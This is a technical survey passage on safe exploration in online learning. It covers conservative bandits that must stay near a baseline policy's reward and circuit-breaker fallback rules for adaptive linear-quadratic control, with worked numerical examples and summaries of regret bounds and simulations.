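Ghosh and colleagues tested RLB on Yahoo search-ranking data with 500 arms and 50 features, where the rewards were clearly not linear. With 70 plays per arm, RLB correctly chose UCB, but the test took 3,570 rounds. With ten plays per arm, the test took 510 rounds, but the intervals were so wide that they overlapped, so RLB chose OFUL and had high regret.

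A test can correctly reject linearity and still trigger an unnecessary switch. *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (2023) identifies problems on which LinUCB, a close relative of OFUL, keeps its optimal regret even though the linear model is wrong. *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025) obtains sublinear regret without a switch by assuming that the model error is small for nearly optimal arms and larger only for clearly worse ones. Safe-FALCON's check can tolerate a wrong model of this kind because it tests for lost reward rather than poor fit.

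RLB can't correct a wrong choice after the test. Cutkosky and colleagues avoid this by using their method for combining learners on LinUCB and ordinary UCB. The choice between the two can then change throughout the run, and the regret bound adapts to whether the rewards are linear.

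## Conservative bandits: exploring on a budget set by a known baseline

A company with a working policy may care less about regret than about never earning much less than that policy would have. In a conservative bandit problem, the existing policy is called the baseline, and in every round the learner's total expected reward so far must be at least a fraction 1 − α of what the baseline would have earned. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a company that wants to test new website content but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any time, so α = 0.1.

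In conservative bandits, the baseline is the backup. It never learns, so its regret is linear if a better arm exists. TS-MR instead falls back on OFUL, which does learn and needs no known reward level. The algorithm that acts when the monitor allows it is usually a UCB algorithm with a good regret bound. This algorithm may earn very little reward in the early rounds, when it tries every arm.

### What 200 baseline rounds pay for

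Let μ₀ be the baseline's mean reward and μ(aₛ) the mean of the arm played in round s. The promise is

μ(a₁) + … + μ(a_t) ≥ (1 − α)·μ₀·t for every round t.

The budget is the difference between the two sides of the constraint. Playing the baseline adds αμ₀ to it, and playing an arm with mean μ changes it by μ − (1 − α)μ₀, so only arms with a mean below (1 − α)μ₀ reduce it.

Suppose μ₀ = 0.5 and α = 0.1. After 200 baseline rounds, the learner has collected a reward of 100 and needed only 90, so the budget is 10. A pull of an unknown arm may yield no reward, which reduces the budget by 0.45. The learner can make 22 such pulls, which use 9.9 of the budget, but a 23rd would bring the total to 10.35. From then on, each further pull requires nine baseline rounds, each of which adds 0.05 to the budget.

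### Conservative UCB

Conservative UCB, the algorithm of Wu and colleagues, doesn't save up first. In each round, it takes these steps:

1. Compute an upper and a lower confidence limit for every arm's mean, with the lower limit never below 0.
2. Find the arm with the highest upper limit, as UCB would.
3. Add up the current lower limits of all arms played so far, once per play, and the lower limit of the proposed arm.
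4. If this pessimistic total is at least (1 − α)μ₀t, play the proposed arm. Otherwise play the baseline.

The rule recomputes step 3 with the latest limits, so a pull that counted as worthless when it happened may count for 0.3 later.

In a simplified example, a single alternative arm has mean 0.6 and noise of scale 1, its observed average is always 0.6, and the failure probability is 1%. For about the first 100 pulls, the arm's lower limit is 0, and the rule plays nine baseline rounds for each pull. The lower limit then rises, and each pull requires fewer baseline rounds. After nearly 700 pulls and about 1,600 baseline rounds, the arm's own rewards are enough to permit further pulls, and the rule never returns to the baseline. The 1,600 rounds add 160 to the regret, whether the run lasts 10,000 rounds or a million. If α is 0.05 instead, the rule needs about 4,000 baseline rounds.

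### The extra regret and the lower bound

With K alternative arms, Wu and colleagues prove that Conservative UCB keeps the promise with high probability and has regret of order

√(KTL) + KL/(αμ₀),

where L grows like log T. The first term is UCB's usual regret, and the second is the cost of the promise. The more detailed version of the second term is proportional to

(L/(αμ₀)) · Σ Δ₀/max{Δᵢ, Δ₀ − Δᵢ},

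where Δ₀ is the baseline's gap to the best arm and Δᵢ is that of arm i. The cost is therefore small if the baseline is nearly optimal and the alternatives are clearly worse.

A simpler method, BudgetFirst, plays the baseline until the budget covers UCB's worst-case regret for the whole run, and then runs UCB without a monitor. If that regret is at most R, BudgetFirst needs R/(αμ₀) baseline rounds. In the example this is 20R rounds, so keeping the promise multiplies the regret bound instead of adding a term to it.

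Wu and colleagues also prove that, if μ₀ is not too close to 0 or 1, any algorithm that keeps the promise has expected regret of at least about the larger of K/(51αμ₀) and √(KT)/7.2 on some problem. Conservative UCB's regret matches the order of this lower bound up to logarithmic factors. The bound holds even if the learner only has to meet the promise in the last round, so requiring this in every round doesn't worsen the order of the regret.

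Wu and colleagues simulated a baseline with mean reward 0.5 and four alternatives, one with mean 0.6 and three with mean 0.4, averaging about 4,000 runs per setting. Unbalanced MOSS, an algorithm that satisfies the baseline constraint only at the end, had very low regret because it could explore early, but it violated the constraint in early rounds. With α = 0.1, Conservative UCB's average regret eventually came close to that of plain UCB.

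When μ₀ is unknown, the algorithm estimates the baseline's mean like that of any other arm and uses the baseline's upper confidence limit to compute the total reward it must guarantee. This only raises a constant in the regret bound from 6 to 7. With adversarial rewards, the extra regret from the baseline constraint rises to order KL²/(αμ₀)², so the factor 1/(αμ₀) = 20 becomes 400. Wu and colleagues leave open whether this increase is necessary.

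### Why fallback rounds come early

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, derive the number of baseline rounds from the regret bound of the exploring algorithm alone. Suppose that this algorithm's regret after m rounds of its own is at most C√m. Its reward is then at least (μ₀ + Δ₀)m − C√m, and the promise requires (1 − α)μ₀m, so its shortfall is at most

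C√m − (αμ₀ + Δ₀)m.

The first term dominates while m is small, and the second does once m is large. The shortfall therefore rises to a peak of C²/(4(αμ₀ + Δ₀)) and then falls below zero for good. Since each baseline round contributes αμ₀, the number of baseline rounds that covers the peak is

C²/(4αμ₀(αμ₀ + Δ₀)).

The horizon T appears only through any logarithms in C. For C = 10, Δ₀ = 0.1, μ₀ = 0.5 and α = 0.1, the peak comes after about 1,100 exploring rounds, and about 3,300 baseline rounds are enough. In a run of a million rounds, BudgetFirst would play 200,000 baseline rounds, because it covers the regret of the whole run and doesn't count the reward that the exploring algorithm soon earns beyond what the promise requires.

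Yang and colleagues' first algorithm, Budget-Exploration, plays all these baseline rounds at the start and then switches permanently to the exploring algorithm. It requires Δ₀, which is rarely known in practice. Setting Δ₀ to 0 in the formula is always safe, but in the example this triples the number of baseline rounds to 10,000. Their second algorithm, LCBCE, doesn't need Δ₀. Like Conservative UCB, it compares a pessimistic total with the promise in every round, but it works with any exploring algorithm that supplies lower confidence limits for its policies.

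Each baseline round adds Δ₀ to the regret, so the promise costs an amount of order

C²Δ₀/(αμ₀(αμ₀ + Δ₀)),

with C² equal to K for ordinary bandits and d² for linear ones. Yang and colleagues prove a matching lower bound for both. An algorithm that plays fewer baseline rounds can't cover the early losses that every learner risks on some problem. The formula also refines the earlier K/(αμ₀), which in the example is 20 per arm whatever the baseline's quality. The new figure is 13 per arm for Δ₀ = 0.1 and 3.3 for Δ₀ = 0.01.

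### CLUCB: the linear version

Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, apply the same idea to OFUL, under the name CLUCB. Let z be the sum of the vectors of all actions OFUL has chosen so far, including the proposed one. CLUCB plays the proposed action if

(known rewards of past baseline rounds) + ⟨z, θ̂⟩ − β‖z‖ ≥ (1 − α) × (baseline's total reward up to now).

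The expression ⟨z, θ̂⟩ − β‖z‖ is the lowest total reward under any parameter in the confidence ellipsoid. Bounding the total directly is tighter than adding up a separate bound for each action, because the same parameter determines all the rewards and can't give every action its lowest reward at once.

CLUCB's regret is of order d√T, up to logarithms, plus a term that doesn't grow with T. The proof bounds the number of baseline rounds by the peak of a shortfall, as above. The last line of this proof gives

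n ≤ 1 + (114d²(S√λ + σ)²/(αr(αr + Δ)))·(logarithm)²,

where r is the baseline's minimum reward, Δ its minimum gap, and S, λ and σ are the constants from the definition of β. The theorem as printed omits the factor αr from the denominator and so understates the bound. With d = 4, S = λ = σ = 1, actions of length at most 1, a failure probability of 0.001 and the r, Δ and α of the running example, the correct bound is about 130 million rounds. It doesn't depend on the horizon, but it only becomes informative in runs longer than that.

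Actual fallback periods are far shorter. Kazerouni and colleagues simulated 100 arms in four dimensions, with the tenth-best arm as the baseline, and averaged 1,000 runs of 40,000 rounds. CLUCB followed the baseline at first, and did so for longer when α was smaller. Its regret per round then approached that of the unconstrained algorithm. CLUCB never violated the baseline constraint, while the unconstrained algorithm violated it in a significant share of the first 1,000 rounds, especially for small α.

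### Stricter promises

The guarantee so far covers only expected rewards, so an unlucky run may still earn less than the required amount. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the guarantee to the rewards actually received, for uses such as health care and investment where losses larger than the baseline's are unacceptable.

*Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) requires every action to have an expected reward of at least 1 − α times the baseline's. The learner can't build up a budget for exploration under this rule, so it can never try an arm whose expected reward might be zero. It has to explore with actions that are already certain to meet this threshold, such as small changes to the baseline action.

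In reinforcement learning, exploration can leave the system in a bad state, and switching to the baseline then may not restore the budget at once. The learner also has to estimate what the baseline would have earned in states the run never reached. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) makes this estimate with a learned model of the environment, and leaves open whether a model-free algorithm can meet the baseline guarantee and still have regret of order √T.

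### When the baseline's reward is uncertain

If the learner doesn't know the baseline's mean reward, it can compare the lower limit on a proposed action's mean reward with the upper limit on the baseline's. This counts the same uncertainty twice. Suppose the proposed action is identical to the baseline and the mean of both lies between 0.4 and 0.6. With α = 0.1, the comparison gives 0.4 − 0.9 × 0.6 = −0.14, so the action seems to reduce the budget, when it actually adds a tenth of its mean, which is at least 0.04.

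*Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* (Cheng, 2026) avoids this by bounding the difference directly. For a proposed action x and a baseline action b, the algorithm applies the confidence ellipsoid to the single vector x − (1 − α)b, in which shared errors largely cancel. A second improvement, called refresh, recomputes the bound on the whole past with the latest ellipsoid, so early pessimism doesn't permanently reduce the budget. It keeps the old bound if that is higher, so the learner doesn't lose credit it has already secured when new data arrive.

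Cheng tested both changes on simulated linear rewards with five features, 32 new candidate actions per round and α = 0.05. Cheng ran 256 episodes in each of 36 settings, and each episode began with 20 past observations and lasted 200 rounds. The table below covers the setting in which the best possible candidate's reward is 9% higher than the baseline's. It gives the share of rounds in which each method fell back to the baseline, and the method's reward relative to always playing the baseline.

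| Method | Fallback, varied past data | Reward | Fallback, baseline-only past data | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate bounds | 88.2% | 1.008 | 94.1% | 1.001 |
| Direct bound on the difference | 19.4% | 1.056 | 91.8% | 1.001 |
| Direct bound with refresh | 0.5% | 1.061 | 12.1% | 1.019 |
| No monitor | 0% | 1.061 | 0% | 1.027 |

The direct bound removes most of the unnecessary fallback when the past data are varied, but without refresh it helps little when the data come only from the baseline, as they would in many companies. The monitored methods never broke the promise in any setting, whereas the version without a monitor broke it in 16.4% of the episodes with baseline-only data. The simulated rewards were exactly linear and the algorithm was given the noise level, so the results don't show how well the certificates would work if the model were wrong.

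### Conservative dueling bandits

In a dueling bandit, the learner shows a user two items and observes only which one the user prefers. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) shows that CLUCB's test can fail completely in this setting. The probability that one item wins depends only on the difference between the two items' utilities, so raising all utilities by the same amount would not change it. A lower bound on the total utility can therefore stay loose however much data the learner collects, and the test may keep rejecting exploration. In one of the paper's examples, which has two features, the learner incurs linear regret even though it knows the baseline's utilities exactly.

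They instead score each item by its probability of beating the best available item. This score is at most 1/2. They promise that the scores of the better item in each pair add up to at least 1 − α times the baseline's total. If the confidence ellipsoid shows that a pair's average utility is at most c below the best item's, the better item's score is at least 1/2 − c/4.

Suppose the baseline's score is 0.4 and α = 0.1, so each round requires 0.36. A pair with c = 0.4 has a guaranteed score of 0.4 and adds 0.04 to the budget. A pair with c = 1 has a guaranteed score of only 0.25 and uses up 0.11, which takes three fallback rounds to build up.

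The fallback must also change, because comparing the baseline item with itself would give a random result and no information. MaxInP-BC, Deb and colleagues' algorithm for linear utilities, instead pairs the baseline with the promising item that would be most informative to compare with it. The pair is safe whatever the second item is, because only the better of the two counts. The regret is of order d√T, up to logarithms and a factor for the range of utilities, plus a term that doesn't grow with T.

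Deb and colleagues ran 50 simulated problems of 10,000 rounds each, with 50 items, ten features and α = 0.05, which required the total score to stay at or above 0.95 of the baseline's. Without this requirement, the algorithm's total score fell to 0.839 of the baseline's on average and stayed below 0.95 for about 100 rounds. MaxInP-BC, which enforces the requirement, never fell below 0.991 but had 1.39 times the regret of the unconstrained algorithm. Always showing the baseline had 3.5 times the regret of MaxInP-BC.

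A second algorithm, for general utility functions, kept its ratio at or above 1.014 with α at 0.02, while its unconstrained counterpart's ratio fell to 0.862. These ratios are averages over the 50 problems, so they don't rule out violations in single runs. The constrained algorithm's regret was 2.69 times its counterpart's. Deb and colleagues shrank the confidence width by a tuned factor, 0.05 for MaxInP-BC, so the proof doesn't cover the algorithms they tested.

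### Why constant loss against a fixed arm is impossible

A 1 − α promise allows a loss that grows with time. In the running example, the allowed loss is 0.05 per round, or 50,000 after a million rounds. A stricter promise would limit the total loss against the baseline to a constant, however long the run. The learner can keep this stricter promise with almost no increase in its other regret if it sees the rewards of all actions after each round, but not if it has only bandit feedback and the baseline always plays the same arm.

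Suppose that rewards are 0 or 1, the baseline arm has mean 0.5, and the learner may lose at most 1 in expectation. If the only other arm has mean 0.4, each pull of it loses 0.1 on average, so the learner can pull it at most ten times on average in the whole run. Ten pulls are too few to tell whether the other arm's mean is 0.4 or 0.6. If it is 0.6, a standard information bound implies that the learner still plays the baseline in at least half the rounds of a long run with probability at least about 22%. Its expected regret is then at least about 0.011T, or 11,000 after a million rounds. Playing the baseline more doesn't help, because it gives no information about the other arm.

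*The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits* (Lattimore, 2015) determines, up to constant factors, the whole trade-off between regret against the baseline and regret against the other arms when rewards are stochastic. If the regret against the baseline over T rounds is at most B, the regret against the K other arms must be of order at least KT/B. With four other arms and a million rounds, both regrets can be about 2,000. Reducing the regret against the baseline to 20 raises the other to about 200,000.

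### A baseline that explores by itself

The impossibility no longer holds if the baseline chooses at random and gives every action a probability of at least p > 0. Playing the baseline then provides data on all actions without loss relative to it. With p = 0.01, 10,000 baseline rounds include about 100 or more plays of each action.

*Best of Both Worlds: Regret Minimization versus Minimax Play* (Müller, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) uses this to limit the expected loss against the baseline to 1, while keeping the regret against the best action of order √T/p, up to logarithmic factors. In each round, the algorithm follows a learner with probability w and the baseline otherwise. It divides each observed loss by the probability of playing that action, as Exp3 does, and uses these estimates to compare all actions.

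Let R be the learner's regret bound. The algorithm starts with w = 1/R. When the baseline's estimated loss exceeds that of the best action by more than 2R, the algorithm restarts the learner and doubles w.

The loss stays constant because the gains from completed phases offset most of the possible loss in the next one. At the end of a phase, the baseline is more than 2R behind the best action and the learner is at most about R behind, so the learner is ahead of the baseline by about R. The algorithm follows the learner only with probability w, so it gains wR, which is 1 in the first phase, 2 in the second and 4 in the third. If the run ends in the fourth phase, the learner may lose up to R against the baseline there, and the algorithm then loses at most 8. The earlier gains total 7, so the net loss is at most 1.

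The regret bound is larger by a factor of 1/p. Müller and colleagues prove that regret of order √(T/p) is unavoidable for some baselines, so the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of √(1/p). The constants also matter. With three actions, p = 1/3 and 10,000 rounds, R is about 445, and the bounds for the individual phases add up to more than 8,000.

Their main application is repeated two-player games. In a symmetric zero-sum game, a minimax strategy never loses money on average, but it may win nothing against a weak opponent. A low-regret algorithm exploits weak opponents but can lose on the order of √T while it learns. Müller and colleagues tested their combination on Kuhn poker, a simplified three-card game, in five runs of 1,000 rounds each. Against an opponent who always bet with the worst card, the minimax strategy won nothing. The combined algorithm first played cautiously and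 then won at nearly the best possible rate. It lost no money in any comparison.

The minimax strategy for Kuhn poker never uses some actions, so the algorithm had to exclude those actions too. The limit on losses still holds, but the algorithm can't exploit an opponent if doing so requires an excluded action. *Prudent-Banker* (2026) extends the same doubling scheme to problems with delayed feedback.

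### COMPASS-Hedge and DUET

*Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) presents COMPASS-Hedge, the counterpart for full information, where the learner sees the losses of all actions after each round, just as an investor can see the returns of assets they didn't buy. The baseline therefore doesn't need to play every action.

The algorithm's loss against the baseline is of order (log T)². Like SAO and SAPO, it handles both stochastic and adversarial losses, with regret of order (log T)²/Δ in the stochastic case and √T in the adversarial case, up to further logarithmic factors. It doesn't need T or the gap Δ as input. The adversarial guarantee holds only if the total size of the adversary's reactions to the learner's past choices is limited.

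DUET, the algorithm from the previous section for actions that combine several arms, gets only partial feedback, so its baseline must explore. This requirement is easier to meet than in Müller and colleagues' setting, because the baseline has to cover every arm but not every combination. With three arms, a baseline that plays arms 1 and 2 together half the time and arms 2 and 3 together the other half is enough, although it never combines arms 1 and 3. In a road network, each road must lie on some route that the baseline uses, but the baseline never has to take the best route.

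DUET's logarithmic loss against the baseline is higher than the constant 1 in Müller and colleagues' result, but DUET does not need the length of the run as an input. Hu and colleagues also show that coverage is still needed when the allowed loss is logarithmic rather than constant. If the baseline leaves an arm untried, keeping the loss to order log T on every problem can force regret of order T/log T against the best action. As in the two-arm example, if the untried arm differs from the baseline by only about 1/log T, the learner can pull it only about (log T)² times within the allowed loss, which is just too few to tell reliably whether it is better or worse.

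## Linear-quadratic control: reverting to a stabilising controller when the state grows

A bad action in a bandit problem lowers the reward in that round only. In a dynamical system, such as a chemical plant or a balancing robot, it also changes the state in which the next round starts, so the loss can continue long after the learner has corrected its mistake.

### The linear-quadratic regulator

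The linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) is the standard problem of this kind. The state x is a vector of n numbers, and in each round the controller observes it and chooses an input u, a vector of m numbers. The next state is

x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + w_t,

where w is random noise. Each round costs xᵀQx + uᵀSu, so the aim is to keep the state near zero without large inputs. A controller that knows the matrices A and B can do no better than u = K\*x, with the gain

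K\* = −(S + BᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA.

The matrix P solves the Riccati equation, and xᵀPx is the extra future cost of being in state x. The regret of a learner that doesn't know A and B is its total cost minus T·J\*, where J\* is the lowest possible average cost per round.

The heuristic learner in this section is the certainty-equivalent controller, which estimates A and B by least squares and uses the gain that would be optimal if the estimates were exact. Like greedy choice, it ignores uncertainty in the estimates. The backup is a fixed gain K₀ known to stabilise the system, meaning that without noise, the state would shrink towards zero.

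### How a wrong estimate makes the state explode

Consider a one-dimensional system with A = 0.9, B = 1, noise of variance 1, Q = 1 and no penalty on inputs (S = 0). The best gain is −A/B = −0.9, which cancels the state and leaves only the latest noise, at an average cost of 1 per round. If the learner estimates A correctly but estimates B as 0.4, it uses a gain of −0.9/0.4 = −2.25. Each round then multiplies the state by 0.9 − 2.25 = −1.35.

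Without noise, a state that starts at 1 grows to about 400 after 20 rounds, at a total cost of about 200,000. If the learner then stops acting, the state shrinks by 10% per round and takes 57 rounds to return to 1. Those rounds cost another 860,000, about four times as much as the mistake.

The new data would soon correct the estimate of B, but some controllers save computation by updating the gain only in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. A gain adopted in round 1,024 then stays in use for 1,024 rounds, over which growth by a factor of 1.35 per round compounds to 1.35¹⁰²⁴, a number with 134 digits.

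### The circuit breaker

Lu and Mo (2023), in *Almost Surely √T Regret Bound for Adaptive LQR*, add a "circuit-breaking" rule to the certainty-equivalent controller. They assume that the system is stable without any input, so the backup is simply zero input. If the system is unstable but K₀ is known, the same analysis applies to A + BK₀ in place of A, and the backup is u = K₀x. In each round t, the rule takes these steps:

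1. Estimate A and B, and compute the certainty-equivalent gain.
2. If the size of the gain or of the proposed input exceeds log t, switch to the backup for about log t rounds.
3. Otherwise apply the proposed input.
4. In either case, add random probing noise of scale t^(−1/4) to the input.

The paper's introduction describes the breaker as monitoring the state, but the algorithm checks the input and the gain. A large input usually means the state has grown.

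In round 1,000 of the example, the threshold is 6.9. The learner's input is 2.25 times the state, so the breaker trips after four rounds of growth, when the state is about 3.3. The input is then zero for seven rounds, over which the state halves. The control cost of the first such episode is about 60 instead of more than a million, though the breaker keeps tripping until the estimate improves. Because the system shrinks the state on its own, the cap on inputs also keeps the state to order log t with high probability, however wrong the estimates are.

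### Why the backup needs a minimum dwell time

Two controllers that each stabilise a system when used alone can destabilise it when they alternate. Suppose one turns the state (p, q) into (2q, 0) and the other turns it into (0, 2p). Using either one for two rounds in a row brings any state to zero. Alternating them takes (0, 1) to (2, 0), then to (0, 4), then to (8, 0), so the state doubles every round.

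An earlier rule, from Wang and Janson's *Exact Asymptotics for Linear Quadratic Adaptive Control* (2020), reverts to K₀ when the state or the gain is too large, but has no dwell time. Lu and Mo point out that this rule allows frequent switching, so its proof covers only systems whose closed-loop matrices commute (as they always do in one dimension).

With a dwell time, the proof can use the same quantity, xᵀPx, for both controllers. Apart from the noise, the optimal gain and any gain close enough to it shrink xᵀPx by at least a fixed factor every round. The backup may increase it in a single round, but not over a long enough dwell period, because the powers of A tend to zero. If each dwell period counts as one step, eventually every step shrinks xᵀPx, so the order of the steps doesn't matter.

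### Why the breaker stops tripping

The largest of t Gaussian noise terms grows only like √(log t), so once the learned gain is close to optimal, the proposed inputs stay below c·√(log t) for some constant c that depends on the system. This bound is less than the threshold, log t, once log t exceeds c², which happens after about 8,100 rounds for c = 3 and nine million for c = 4. With a fixed threshold, false alarms would never stop, because Gaussian noise eventually exceeds any fixed level.

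### From finitely many trips to √T regret

The probing noise is necessary because the input Kx alone gives the next state (A + BK)x + w, from which only A + BK can be estimated, not A and B separately. Larger noise adds more to the control cost but makes the estimates more accurate. If the noise shrinks like t^(−c), it adds order T^(1−2c) to the total cost. After t rounds it has provided information of order t^(1−2c), so the squared error of the estimates is of order t^(2c−1). The excess cost per round is proportional to the squared error of the gain, so it adds up to order T^(2c). Both totals are of order √T when c = 1/4.

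Previous algorithms achieved √T regret with probability 1 − δ for a δ fixed in advance, and in the remaining runs the learned gain might destabilise the system. Lu and Mo prove that, for every large enough T, regret exceeds C·√T·(log T)⁵ with probability at most 1/T². These probabilities have a finite sum, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma, with probability 1, the bound fails for only finitely many T.

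This argument must also cover the rounds before the last trip, in which the learner may lose a lot. The probability that the last trip comes after round δ^(−1/4), up to a constant factor, is at most of order δ. With δ = 1/T², that round is of order √T, so the early rounds also add only order √T, up to logarithms.

The theorem assumes that the controller observes the whole state, that the noise is Gaussian, that the inputs can steer the state anywhere, and that Q and S are positive definite, so every nonzero input is penalised. The logarithms make the bound very loose. Even without its constant factor, √T·(log T)⁵ exceeds T until T is about 3 × 10¹⁵.

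Lu and Mo tested the controller on a simplified model of the Tennessee Eastman chemical process, with eight state variables and four inputs. They ran 10,000 trials of 300 million rounds each. Average regret per round fell roughly like 1/√T and approached zero even in the worst trial. The breaker never tripped after round 1.4 million, which leaves the last 99.5% of every run without a trip. They didn't test a version without the breaker, so the experiment doesn't show how much damage the breaker prevented.

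### A permanent abort with a tiny probability

*Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR* (Vignola, Zeilinger and Lee, 2026) studies systems in which the objective doesn't penalise some or all inputs, and reduces expected regret to order (log T)². Its algorithm doesn't need permanent probing, because some estimation errors are harmless.

In the one-dimensional example, a learner that uses the optimal gain can't distinguish A = 0.9 and B = 1 from A = 1.8 and B = 2, but both models have the same best gain, −A/B = −0.9. If inputs are penalised as heavily as the state (S = 1), models that the learner can't distinguish may have different best gains. The best gain for A = 0.9 and B = 1 is then −0.54, and under that gain the system behaves just like one with A = 1.44 and B = 2, whose best gain is −0.61. Vignola and colleagues' condition, controller identifiability, requires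 that any error the learner can't detect under optimal control has no second-order effect on the cost.

The algorithm first uses K₀ with random noise for a warm-up of order log T rounds. It then uses the certainty-equivalent gain and updates it at regular intervals. If the estimated model has no valid controller, or if the gain or the state exceeds a limit, the algorithm returns to K₀ for the rest of the run, just as Greedy-First switches only once.

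The abort adds little to expected regret because it is unlikely. In the example, zero input has a cost of about 5.3 per round instead of 1, so an early abort in a run of 10,000 rounds adds about 43,000 to regret. If this happened with probability 1%, it would add about 430 to expected regret, and that figure would grow in proportion to T. The warm-up is long enough to keep the failure probability below 1/T², which reduces the contribution to about 0.0004. Without the abort, a failure probability this small would not be enough, because a state that grows by a factor of 1.35 per round for 1,000 rounds leads to a cost with 261 digits, and multiplying by 1/T² removes only eight of them.

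The (log T)² bound requires Gaussian noise of known variance, a known T, the gain K₀, rough bounds on the system, and controller identifiability. A learner can't generally check identifiability in advance, but it holds if all inputs are free and the learner knows in which directions they can push the state. Vignola and colleagues show that free inputs alone aren't enough by constructing a family of systems whose optimal inputs are so small that they reveal almost nothing about B. Every learner has regret of order √T on some of these systems.

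The bound also applies only to expected regret. In a single run, even the optimal controller's total cost differs from T·J\* by order √T because of the noise.

The warm-up formula is impractical. In the one-dimensional example it gives more than 15 million × log(5T) rounds, so a run of 300 million rounds would consist entirely of warm-up. Vignola and colleagues simulated a pole balanced on a cart, with the warm-up set to 2,000 rounds and the limits chosen by hand. Over 700,000 rounds and 100 repetitions, regret was consistent with the bound when the learner was given the direction in which the input acts, and grew visibly faster when it wasn't. The limits were never exceeded, so the simulation didn't test the abort.

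### Fallback until a mode has enough data

*Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* (Chekan, Etesami and Langbort, 2026) considers a system with several modes, each with its own unknown A and B. One example is a patient whose body responds differently to each treatment. The physician chooses the next treatment, and the algorithm decides the dose and how long to wait before switching. The algorithm learns which mode comes next only after the previous switch.

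Every mode has a dwell time here, not just the backup. Let r₁ and r₂ be the ratios of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of P in the current and the next mode, and let η be the smallest fraction by which a round in the current mode shrinks xᵀPx. The algorithm waits for τ rounds, where

r₁·r₂·(1 − η)^τ ≤ α,

so that the expected squared state at the next change is at most α times its previous value, plus a constant for the noise. With r₁ = r₂ = 4, η = 0.2 and α = 0.5, the wait is 16 rounds.

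The monitor counts data instead of watching the state. At the recommended setting, the algorithm uses the learned gain in a mode only if

(n + c)^(1/4) ≥ log(2dt/δ),

where n is the number of rounds spent in that mode, d is the number of state variables and c is a constant. Otherwise it uses that mode's known stabilising gain. Fallback time per mode is thus at most of order (log t)⁴. With c = 0, d = 1 and δ = 0.01, that is about 133,000 rounds in a run of a million and 210,000 in a run of ten million.

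The theorem's constants make this test redundant, however. As printed, their formulas are circular and have no solution for a system with A = 0.9 and B = 1. Restoring a denominator that the proof drops gives a solution, but c is then above 10²⁹, so the test is passed from the first round in any feasible run and the backup never acts. Stability depends instead on a separate assumption that the learner starts with an estimate of every mode's A and B. In this example, the estimate's error must be below 10⁻¹³.

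Chekan and colleagues compare their algorithm with one that knows all the modes but not their order. With M modes, regret over N changes is at most of order M^(1/4)·N^(3/4) plus the number of "malignant" changes, up to logarithms. A change is malignant unless every state is at least as costly in the old mode as in the new one. If all modes have different matrices P, a series of harmless changes cannot return to an earlier mode, so at least one in every M consecutive changes is malignant. The bound therefore grows linearly with N. The paper reports no simulations.

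### If the stabilising controller is wrong or unknown

All these rules assume that a stabilising gain is already known, even though the system's dynamics are not. If the plant is stable on its own, zero input is enough. If it is unstable, rough knowledge of the dynamics may be enough. For example, if A = 1.2 and B lies between 0.5 and 1.5, a gain of −1 stabilises the system for every possible B, because it multiplies the state by a factor between −0.3 and 0.7. But if B could be either 1 or −1, no single gain works, because B = 1 requires a gain between −2.2 and −0.2 and B = −1 requires one between 0.2 and 2.2.

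A backup that fails to stabilise the system can be worse than no backup. Suppose A is 1.05 in the one-dimensional example, but the designer believes the system is stable. Once the state is large, even the correct gain produces an input above log t. The breaker replaces this input with zero, the state grows by 5% per round during the dwell time, and the next proposed input is larger still. The learner may therefore never be able to use the correct gain, even after finding it. In a conservative bandit, a poor baseline loses at most a fixed amount per round.

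Even a correct backup can let the state grow at first, as Wang and Janson note. Suppose that under K₀ the state (p, q) becomes (0.9p + 10q, 0.9q) each round. Starting from (0, 1), the state grows to a size of about 39 within ten rounds before it shrinks. It takes 63 rounds to fall below its original size, and a dwell time of log t reaches 63 only after about 10²⁷ rounds. Lu and Mo measure the state by xᵀPx in their proof, so their figure would differ, but their theorem holds for any finite delay of this kind. In Wang and Janson's simulations, regret was lower when K₀ was closer to the optimal gain, while raising the limit on the learned gain from 5 to 1,000 made little difference.

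Learning without a known stabilising gain is possible, but the guarantees are weaker. *On Adaptive Linear-Quadratic Regulators* (Shirani Faradonbeh, Tewari and Michailidis, 2018) assumes only that such a gain exists. According to Lu and Mo, the paper's √T regret bound relies on a stabilising set estimated from finite data, which can be wrong with positive probability. Guo's 1996 method uses a weighted form of least squares that converges even on data from an unstable run. Its regret is sublinear with probability 1, but Lu and Mo consider it unclear whether the rate is √T.

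The state may also grow greatly before the learner knows enough to control it. Least squares needs at least n + m rounds to determine A and B, or 12 for a system the size of the Tennessee Eastman model. If an unstable system of that size doubled its state every round, the state would grow about 4,000-fold before the first complete estimate. This might break a real machine or push it outside the range where a linear model is accurate. The linear cart–pole model, for instance, is accurate only while the pole is nearly upright.
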